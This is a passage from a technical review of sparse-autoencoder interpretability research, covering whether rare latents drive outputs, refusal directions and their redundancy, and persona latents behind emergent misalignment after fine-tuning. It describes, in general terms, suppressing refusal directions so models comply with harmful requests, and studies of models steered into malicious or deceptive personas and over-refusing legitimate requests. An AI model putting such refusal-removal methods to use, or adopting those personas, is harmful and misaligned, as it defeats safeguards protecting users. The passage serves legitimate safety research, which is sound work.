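If rare latents usually had large conditional effects, one could assume without testing that a rare safety-relevant feature was influential. Sarkar and Deka looked for such a relationship in 20 SAEs of four architectures, comparing how often latents fired with whether they belonged to the causal set, meaning the latents above the attribution threshold. In three architectures (gated, p-anneal and standard ReLU), the rank correlation was between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarer latents were more likely to be causal. In the TopK architecture it was +0.74, and over all 20 SAEs it was +0.24.

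The negative correlations would be impressive if they held up, because an average score already favours latents that fire often. A latent that fires a hundredth as often as another must have a conditional effect more than a hundred times as large to get the higher score.

There are several reasons to doubt these results. Sarkar and Deka predicted in advance that the overall correlation would exceed +0.70, and it did not. The negative pattern appeared only when they separated the architectures. They attribute the TopK exception to its rule of keeping only the strongest latents, which ties how often a latent fires to how strong it is. This may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

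The causal set also depends partly on how it is defined. The threshold marks the top 2 per cent of latents in a reference SAE, however large or small their effects are. If every latent has a different firing rate, a label that applies to only 2 per cent of latents cannot have a rank correlation with firing rate stronger than about ±0.24. Correlations such as −0.70 must therefore come from a much larger causal set, from grouping latents before comparing them, or from comparing whole SAEs. Sarkar and Deka do not specify which. If they compared whole SAEs, each architecture supplied only about five data points, and the result has little bearing on rare and common latents within one SAE.

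Their attribution scores also agree poorly with ablation. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, and the 0.19 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they replaced the trained encoder with a random one that made nearly every latent fire, the number of "causal" latents rose from 328 to 3,040, so a latent can apparently count as causal largely because it is active.

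Single-token latents allow a rough comparison that does not depend on attribution, because a latent for one word fires about as often as the word occurs. Cho and colleagues grouped such latents by type of word and counted how many changed the word's score by more than 0.1 when ablated.

| Type of word | Typical frequency rank in GPT-2's vocabulary | Average change in score | Latents with a change above 0.1 |
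|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 500–5,000 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 50–500 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 1,200–4,500 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 1,500–6,100 | −0.063 | 13% |

A latent's effect seems to depend more on the kind of word than on how common the word is. Function words are the most common type, and their latents had more effect than those for nouns, but latents for numbers had the most effect.

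The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that held firing rate roughly constant. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that Gemma-2-2B solves by following examples or rules in the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern. For each task, the researchers found the latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the prompts and deleted them together. As controls, they deleted 20 other sets of latents, each the same size as the original set and with similar firing rates and strengths.

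On a task in which pairs of trigger words determine the answer, deleting nine TopK latents reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while deleting matched controls left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Deleting the targeted latents reduced accuracy more than deleting the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, with drops ranging from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. A model can therefore depend much more on some latents than on others that fire equally often and equally strongly, although the experiment deleted whole sets and so does not establish that any single latent was necessary.

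Rarity may also predict whether a latent survives pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorted latents into five groups by firing rate and checked how many survived. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most common. This suggests that rare latents are not just noise, but a latent can survive pruning without influencing the output.

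### The size of an ablation

Rare latents tend to fire more weakly, so ablating them disturbs the model less. Noël found that ablation changed the activation by a median of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most common tenth. Since variance grows with the square of strength, a typical firing in the rarest group would add about a seventeenth as much squared size as one in the most common group. This strengthens the second premise but complicates the third, because a raw ablation effect depends on both how strongly a latent fires and how sensitive the model is to its direction.

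Adjusting for the size of the change to the activation can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained SAE's latents with latents that fired equally often in an untrained SAE with random directions. By raw KL divergence, the trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change, they had 1.69 times the effect. Both differences were statistically significant, but the samples were small (40 latents in one group and 35 in the other). After this adjustment, firing rate no longer predicted effect in either SAE.

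Whether to divide the effect by the size of the change depends on the purpose. Testing whether the model is unusually sensitive to rare directions requires removing differences in size. The raw effect is more relevant for testing whether a rare feature decides the output in normal use, where the feature acts at its natural strength. Dividing by size is also only a partial correction, because KL divergence grows with the square of the size for small changes, so larger changes still tend to score higher after dividing once.

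These findings fit poorly with the negative correlations in Sarkar and Deka's study. If common latents fire more often and also have larger raw effects where they fire, because they are stronger, then their average effects must be larger too. We would then expect a positive correlation, like the one for TopK.

### The choice of token

A conditional effect is an average over the tokens where a latent fires, so it can hide large differences between those tokens. Noël measured 200 latents in six versions of an SAE, at six tokens for each latent in each version. The choice of token accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance in the effects, and the identity of the latent accounted for 16.9 per cent.

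Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, but strength barely predicted effect. The token's position, the latent's strength there and the rank of that strength among the latent's six tokens together explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in effect between tokens. The token selected this way also depends on the SAE. In pairs of public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, only 30 to 48 per cent of matching latents fired most strongly at the same token.

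Much of the apparent difference between SAEs in a latent's effect came from measuring at different tokens. When Noël measured the same latents at shared tokens, the share of variance due to this difference fell from 7.6 per cent to approximately zero in Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9 to 2.4 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. The 67.4 per cent figure comes from an earlier analysis. After making this correction, Noël withdrew that analysis's main conclusion, that causal importance is not a property of the latent, but still treats the token's large share as a finding. Both models belong to the Gemma family, and the six SAEs had far less training than public ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models or SAEs.

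One striking example is therefore weak evidence about a safety-relevant feature, because a latent may determine the answer to one harmful request and have no effect on the answer to another, even if it fires equally strongly on both.

### Choosing latents by their activations

Researchers often find features by looking for latents whose activity accompanies a behaviour, and then assume that those latents cause it. Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone generally cannot establish the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. Their simplest case has two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a direction $v$ perpendicular to the difference between them. Let $F$ be the function that turns activations into an output, and consider the alternative

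$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v \cdot (x - x_1).$$

The extra term is zero on both prompts, so the two functions give identical outputs there, and no correlation or classifier using only these prompts can distinguish them. But steering one unit along $v$ changes the output by $t$ more under the second function than under the first, and $t$ can be any number. More prompts help only with directions along which their activations differ. In practice, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those directions, partly because each group contained at most eleven prompts. Gradients solve the problem because they measure the model's response to changes in activations that the prompts never produce.

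Guo and colleagues fitted linear probes, which predict an output from a latent direction's activity, and compared the fitted slopes with attributions. In all four models, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the slope. For single-latent ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probes. The probes did poorly partly because they read only the final token. They therefore predict no change for latents that are active only earlier, and the comparison counts that prediction as wrong.

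Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. In a broader comparison across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution identified the candidate with the largest steering effect in 16, the activation-based method in 3, and the probe slope in 1.

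Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, found a similar result when they deleted latents from Gemma-2-9B and tested it on questions it had previously answered correctly. Deleting the latent with the highest average activation left 94.8 per cent of the answers intact, while deleting the one with the highest product of gradient and activation left 80.5 per cent. When they deleted the top ten latents in each ranking, the figures fell to 91.8 and 51.2 per cent.

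A latent that fires only on harmful requests is a good candidate for influencing the model's response, but it may only detect those requests. The model could represent that a request is harmful and base its response on something else.

### The same latent in different contexts

Even a latent with a reliable effect may not have the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They ablate one latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change. Each context yields a list of changes, which they rescale to a vector $v_i$ of length 1. The average similarity between these vectors is

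$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

A value of 1 means that ablation always pushes the output in the same direction. A value near zero can mean that the effects are unrelated or that opposing effects cancel, so the next step is to look for more complicated patterns.

Hardly any latents had one consistent direction. Only 3 of 239 latents involved in copying and rule-following did. Among latents connected with facts about which country a city is in, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a third type. Between 14 and 36 per cent of these city latents showed some simpler structure, usually with several directions.

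Ablation removes the same direction from the activation each time, so the variation must arise in later layers. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps the model repeat an earlier word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such a latent can be essential to the task and still have no fixed effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues tested one layer of one model, and many latents fitted none of their categories, including 159 of the 239 in the first group. Their results still undermine the assumption that a latent with a clear label can be used to adjust one behaviour.

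### Testing a particular feature

Neither a low firing rate nor a clear label is enough to predict a latent's effect, so researchers have to test whether each safety-relevant feature decides the output. In the most informative test, they would ablate the feature at many of the tokens where it fires and report how often the model's answer changes, as well as the average change in its probabilities. They would compare the result with ablations of other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. They would ablate any near-duplicates together with the feature, since one can replace another. They would also steer with the feature at strengths that occur naturally.

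Ranking many latents by effect is a less reliable substitute. In GPT-2, for example, the average ablation effect of the 50 highest-ranked latents fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats when Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with massive activations.

It is also hard to collect enough examples of a rare feature firing. Noël's largest collection of text for measuring ablation effects had roughly 790,000 tokens, and a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about eight times in it. Finding 200 examples would take about 20 million tokens. Researchers can write prompts that activate the feature, but its conditional effect on those prompts may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

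## Refusal features

Chat models refuse some requests, typically with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Interpretability researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other safety-relevant behaviour, so it offers the best test of the four premises. Adding a single direction to the activations can make a model refuse almost anything. But many directions have this effect, and it is usually produced by groups of latents. Researchers do not seem to have published how often those latents fire on ordinary text.

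### Computing a refusal direction

The usual method needs two sets of prompts: harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Researchers run the model on both and record its activation at one layer and one token, usually the last token before the response begins. They then average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} y(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} y(x).$$

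Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ is the set of harmless prompts, and $y(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. The vector $r$ is the difference between the centres of the two sets of activations, pointing from harmless to harmful.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that amplifying the direction made chat models refuse harmless requests and that suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful ones. Most later work on refusal builds on this result.

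The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets, including topic, wording and harmfulness as well as refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a second direction in Gemma-2-9B using only harmless prompts. They subtracted the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it wrongly refused. This direction's cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was about 0.10. Noise cannot explain such a low value, because directions computed from two halves of the harmless-prompt data had a similarity of 0.77. The usual direction may therefore represent the harmfulness of a request at least as much as the decision to refuse it.

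### From one direction to several

Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a human being. For each category, they compared 32 prompts that the model should decline with 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma, directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, while directions computed from new samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95. The categories therefore have different directions, although some of the difference may reflect the topics of the prompts.

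In *over-refusal*, a model declines a legitimate request, such as translating a sentence that mentions a dangerous chemical, because the request resembles a harmful one. Models also appear to represent over-refusals differently from harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) covers such cases in Llama-3.1-8B across tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. The average over-refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, and it varied from task to task. Over-refusals also required more principal components to account for 80 per cent of their variance, which Maskey and colleagues interpret as a wider subspace. However, this measure covers all activity on the refused prompts, so part of the extra width may come from the variety of tasks.

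The same study indirectly supports the premise about variance. Maskey and colleagues found that activations separated more cleanly by task than by whether the model refused, even among prompts chosen to provoke refusals. On a scale from −1 to 1, separation between tasks scored 0.45 at the best layer, while separation between refused and answered prompts within a task reached only 0.17.

Models also decline questions because they do not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare this with safety-based refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote prompts in matched groups of four. A group might contain a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real private individual's number, and a nearly identical counterpart to each that the model could properly answer. This matching removes much of the difference in topic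 and wording. They kept 213 groups on which all six of their models behaved as intended.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, so a line midway between them accounts for 85 to 90 per cent of the squared length of each. The overlap was asymmetrical, though. A classifier trained to recognize safety-based refusals was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time on knowledge-based ones, while one trained on knowledge-based refusals was right only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on safety-based ones, not far above guessing.

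| Directions compared | Model | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | Joad and colleagues |
| Hate speech and incomplete questions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.42 | Joad and colleagues |
| General safety and treating the model as human | Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | Joad and colleagues |
| Harmful requests and over-refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | Maskey and colleagues |
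| Safety-based and knowledge-based refusals | Six models | 0.70–0.79 | Son and colleagues |

These results largely contradict the idea that all refusals share one direction, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that different kinds of refusal share a large component.

### Latents for refusal

Sparse autoencoders offer one explanation of how different directions can share a component. Joad and colleagues looked for latents that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. For each prompt, they added up the directions of the top-ranked latents, weighted by activity. These sums had an average similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the refusal direction for the same category.

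In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their 1,000 highest-ranked latents. Directions that combine the same latents in different proportions can still differ considerably. For example, if one direction combines two perpendicular latents in the ratio 3:1 and another combines them in the ratio 1:3, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.6.

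The size of this shared core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues also report that 878 to 893 latents appear in the lists for all 11 categories, which is impossible because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. The overlap between pairs may be inflated. A latent that never fires at the chosen token has a difference of zero in every category, so if fewer than 1,000 latents had a positive difference, an arbitrary selection of the latents tied at zero would fill the rest of each list.

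Other latents were specific to one category, such as requests for harassment or for transcribing audio. However, the labels depend on which examples the labeller is given. A language model labelled one latent as detecting requests with missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but as detecting requests for malware and private information when given only the crime prompts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, likewise found several refusal latents with different triggers in Gemma-2-2B. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, here the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B.

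Some dictionaries capture refusal less well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the refusal direction of the Gemma-2-2B chat model with an SAE trained on the base model and web text. The best single latent had a similarity of 0.10 with the direction. A combination of 64 latents reached 0.51, which recovers about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

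### How rare refusal is

Few web pages contain a request to an assistant, and even fewer contain a harmful request followed by a refusal. In the experiments above, however, about half of the prompts lead to refusals. By the earlier variance formula, the gap between the two averages adds about 2,500 times as much variance in these experiments as it would if only one input in 10,000 were harmful.

The firing rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or tokens. Joad and colleagues measured it at a single token per prompt, where a refusal latent may fire almost every time. But if one conversation in 50 contains a refusal, conversations average 500 tokens, and the latent fires on two tokens per refusal, it would fire on one token in 12,500, even in data made up entirely of chatbot conversations.

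The best experimental evidence on rarity is indirect. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two SAEs for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, each with 32,768 latents. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model, since an SAE trained on the base model with conversations did better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

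The post suggests this is because harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that an SAE gains little by reserving a latent for them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how often they occur. The Pile also contains few requests of any kind, so the shortage may not be specific to harmful ones. In addition, the experiment used only one SAE per dataset.

The problem was hard to see from variance explained, the standard measure of reconstruction. On conversations, the Pile SAE explained 75.4 per cent of the variance and the conversation SAE 81.2 per cent, a modest gap compared with their difference on the refusal direction.

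How rarely a latent fires depends on the model as well as the dataset. Galichin and colleagues ranked their SAE's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this separately for the base and chat models, and the two lists of 64 latents shared only five. Training a model to refuse can therefore change when an existing latent fires, and its firing rate in one model does not reliably predict its rate in another.

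There appear to be no published firing rates or variance shares for refusal latents on ordinary text. For some models, the firing rates of known refusal latents would be easy to look up, because *Neuronpedia*, a public website, lists how often each latent in the Gemma Scope collection fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used these figures to identify latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

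The answer would depend on what counts as a refusal latent. The closest match in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it is a latent for harmful subjects in general and would fire often on news reports and history books. The clearest refusal latent in the conversation SAE fired mainly on formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, and ordinary text does not contain those tokens. The first premise is probably true of narrow latents like this one and less likely to be true of broad ones.

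Even if a refusal latent contributes almost no variance, interference from other features could produce a lot of variance along its direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) suggests that refusal may be less crowded than other features because it concentrates in particular dimensions of the activation. In four models, 51 to 54 per cent of the dimensions held 95 per cent of the direction's squared length, which is close to the roughly 55 per cent expected for a random direction with normally distributed entries. As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the direction while leaving the activations unchanged. This replaces it with an unrelated direction, which would have little effect on refusal whether or not refusal is concentrated in particular dimensions.

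### What steering shows

Steering experiments provide strong evidence that adding a refusal direction is enough to make a model refuse. Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 directions to Gemma's activations while it answered 200 prompts, half of them harmful. At the lowest strength, the model refused 89 to 97 per cent of the harmful prompts and 20 to 29 per cent of the harmless ones. At ten times that strength, it refused at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. Directions made from ten SAE latents had a similar effect, while random latents had a much weaker one.

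The choice of direction had more effect on how the model refused. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, every refusal that Joad and colleagues classified in Gemma cited the limits of an AI system. With the direction for professional advice, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Llama, even the direction for treating the model as human most often produced refusals that cited safety.

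In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between safety and lack of knowledge. They derived an abstention direction from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable problems or false premises. Adding it made three models abstain on 88 to 93 per cent of trivia questions they would otherwise have answered. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama-3.1-8B replied under the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person, and under the safety direction that it couldn't provide the information.

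These interventions are often much larger than anything that occurs naturally. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the added vector was 65 per cent as long as a typical activation in Llama and Qwen, though only 5 per cent as long in Gemma. Adding such a large vector shows that a direction can control refusal, but the third premise is about features at their normal strength. Galichin and colleagues came closer to a natural strength by adding a reconstruction of the difference between the two averages, which made the chat model refuse harmless prompts about half the time.

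There is also strong evidence that these directions are necessary for refusal. In several model families, counteracting them makes models comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. However, counteracting a direction from one category of refusal often leaves other kinds in place.

### Redundancy among latents

A direction can determine whether a model refuses even when no single latent does. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of latents that together sustain refusals. Over 861 harmful prompts, they identified 110 latents in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. Random, same-sized groups of active latents had almost no effect on refusal. Yet 77 of the Llama latents and 1,656 of the Gemma latents were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them.

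Interventions that left out these silent latents were much less effective. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these latents are backups, which start to fire when researchers suppress the latents that normally support refusal. Testing one latent at a time can therefore miss much of the mechanism. A backup that stays silent in normal operation contributes no variance, so it is an extreme case of a feature that matters more than its variance suggests.

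The Llama result warrants some caution. About three quarters of its silent latents became active on special tokens after the intervention, and nearly all of those fired on the first token of the text. That token carries Llama's massive activations, so the new activity might be a side effect of disturbing them. When Prakash and colleagues amplified Llama's silent latents, the model produced garbled text containing the word "no". The evidence is better for Gemma, which described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it.

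Redundancy also appears among the attention and feed-forward components that write to the residual stream. Siu and colleagues found that 28 to 48 per cent of the components before the chosen layer could reproduce most of the effect of intervening on the refusal direction. The remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-Mini but some effect in Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the latter two models have more than one way of producing refusals.

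Some latents seem to have a large effect by themselves. In Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, intervening on the direction of one latent from the conversation SAE changed refusals about as much as intervening on the whole refusal direction. The intervention acted on all activity along the latent's direction, including interference, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the latent's own firing.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer case, in a model that declines some questions and answers others wrongly. Only one of the latents associated with declining caused refusals, by promoting the word "As", a common opening for a refusal. It fired on every refusal but also on 49 per cent of the wrong answers, so whether the model declined must also have depended on how strongly the latent fired or on other activity in the model.

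## Features for deception, misalignment and dangerous knowledge

In several experiments, researchers made a model behave badly by adding a single latent's direction to its activations. This supports the idea that safety-relevant features can determine outputs, but there is little evidence that such features are rare. Few studies have measured how often these latents fire on ordinary text, and some respond to common kinds of writing. In one test on dangerous knowledge, deleting a relevant latent had no effect. In some backdoored models, the signal for bad behaviour lay along the direction with the most variance.

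### Persona latents

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

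They used 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most across nine misaligned versions. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each latent, adding its direction at every token, and had another model grade the answers. For the 40 most effective latents, they ran a finer search over steering strengths, with a limit of 10 per cent on incoherent answers, and kept ten.

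Wang and colleagues call the strongest of these the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, especially those that give the model a new character to play. Steering towards the latent made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm.

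Training on bad advice seems to reinforce this persona directly. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona latent, its prediction loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A model can therefore get better at predicting bad advice by adopting the persona of someone who would give it, and that persona also produces bad behaviour on other subjects.

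Steering of this kind adds the same vector to every token at a layer, which shifts the mean of the activations there but leaves their variance unchanged. Behaviour can therefore change greatly without any change in that layer's variance.

But the intervention is artificial. In the first round, the added vector acted on every token and was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, about three times the strength of an ordinary feature in the earlier worked example.

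Weaker, naturally occurring activity may have no visible effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona latent became clearly more active with only 5 per cent bad data, while the misalignment score stayed at zero. The score rose only when bad data made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. The latent is therefore useful as an early warning, but it can become more active without changing the answers that the test measures.

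### Replication in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies excludes changes caused by the subject matter alone.

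The harmful advice produced misaligned answers to 17 to 35 per cent of general questions, while the good advice produced almost none. Most of the 200 latents whose activity rose most had no obvious connection with misalignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions and chose 126 that seemed relevant across the four models. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering.

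Choosing latents by their descriptions worked far better than choosing them at random. In three of the models, the selected latents produced an average of 2.2 to 4.6 per cent misaligned answers at their best steering strength, compared with 0.06 to 0.2 per cent for random latents from the same top 200. A few latents had much larger effects, and the table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on bad medical advice, before and after steering away from the latent.

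| Latent's label | Model | Rank by rise in activity (medical) | Misaligned answers when added to an aligned model | Effect of steering a misaligned model away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | Gemma 3 27B | 120 | 62.1% | 35.0% → 5.4% |
| AI colonization briefing | Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 4.4% | 35.0% → 4.2% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 35.9% | 27.5% → 0.4% |
| Prescriptive gender morality | Gemma 2 9B | 130 | 35.0% | 27.5% → 11.7% |
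| Sarcastic praise | Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 10.4% | 27.5% → 13.8% |
| Deceptive entrapment tactics | Gemma 2 9B | 13 | 7.1% | 27.5% → 28.3% |

A latent's rise in activity did not predict the effect of steering with it. The amount of misalignment a latent could cause also did not predict how much it could remove. Steering toward the latent for science-fiction scenarios about AI hardly made Gemma 3 misaligned, but steering away from it removed most of the misalignment that fine-tuning had caused. The latent for deceptive entrapment was among the latents whose activity rose most, but steering away from it had no benefit.

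These reductions do not establish that the latents were necessary in the sense used earlier. Unlike ablation, steering away subtracts a fixed vector at every token, including tokens where the latent is inactive, so it may counteract activity from other latents. Steering *towards* suppressed latents worked about as well. For example, adding a latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

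### How often persona latents fire

The SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents and allows 64 to be active per token, so the average latent fires on about one token in 33,000. An individual latent may fire much more or less often than this, and neither study appears to give a firing rate for any persona latent.

Some of the ten latents that steer GPT-4o most strongly probably fire often. One responds to first-person narrative, another to scathing reviews and a third to assorted fiction, all of which are common on the web. Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten seem to respond to the character of a long passage rather than to particular words. If such a latent were active on half the tokens in one document in 1,000, it would fire on one token in 2,000, about 16 times as often as the average latent.

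Vetter and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how often such latents fire. For 23 of the latents that had caused misalignment, they ranked one million web documents by the latent's average activity. This activity fell by a factor of only 3 to 15 between roughly the 1,000th document and the 30,000th, so each latent must have fired at least once in 3 per cent or more of the documents. The sample gave equal space to 24 topics and may therefore overrepresent some subjects that activate these latents. Even so, 3 per cent of documents is not rare, although a latent that fires once in a long document could still be rare per token.

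The same study found no clear relationship between a latent's firing rate and the misalignment it caused (r = 0.17, p = 0.43). However, with only 23 latents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.54, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The calculation also covers only latents that had passed the steering test and measures their effect at the best steering strength, so it provides little evidence on whether rare latents have larger effects than common ones when they fire naturally.

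Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its latents. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But models trained on these human-written documents did not become both misaligned and coherent, even after a language model cleaned up the text and matched it with suitable questions. When GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs, models trained on those pairs gave misaligned answers up to 11 per cent of the time. Raising a latent's activity was apparently not enough by itself to make a model misaligned and coherent, though the rise may have been too small to have this effect.

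### Attribution and the "provocative" latent

Choosing latents by how much their activity rises can miss those with the largest effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tested an alternative that needs only the misbehaving model. They looked for prompts that sometimes led to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and used attribution to estimate which latents made the bad answer more likely.

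Let $y_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{y}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the prediction loss for one answer. Their version of attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((y_t - \bar{y}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the activity along $d_i$ returned to its average. It is large and positive when the activity is above average and makes the answer more likely. Suppose the activity is 3 units above average, and each unit lowers the loss for the bad answer by 0.2 and raises the loss for the good one by 0.1. The attributions are then 0.6 for the bad answer and −0.3 for the good one, a difference of 0.9.

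Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over all the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations $y_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ, and much of what the answers have in common cancels out. Every prompt can lead to the behaviour, so the average is not diluted as it would be over general text.

The first of two case studies used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. In each case, the researchers steered with the 100 latents that had the largest difference in attribution and with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The attribution list contained more latents that could cause or reduce the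 behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not find this surprising, because attribution, unlike a difference in activity, estimates an effect on the output.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. When used to steer a well-behaved model, it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other latent tested. The 53 per cent must be in percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering.

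The text that most activates this latent consists of long political arguments about policy, government and ideology. Steering with the latent, however, produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so the researchers named it the "provocative" latent. Someone who saw only the text would probably have labelled it "political commentary", and a safety researcher searching for dangerous latents might have passed over it. The researchers give no firing rate, but political argument is common online, so this latent is a poor example of a rare feature. It also fires on a great deal of text without causing anything like the behaviour that steering produces.

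For simplicity, their formula leaves out the SAE's encoder and uses all the activity along a latent's direction. In the worked example earlier, other features caused more than 99.9 per cent of the variance along a rare feature's direction. A high attribution therefore identifies a direction that matters on these prompts, but the latent itself may not have fired. The steering experiments don't show whether it did, because they add the direction even when the latent is inactive.

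### Latents labelled as deceptive

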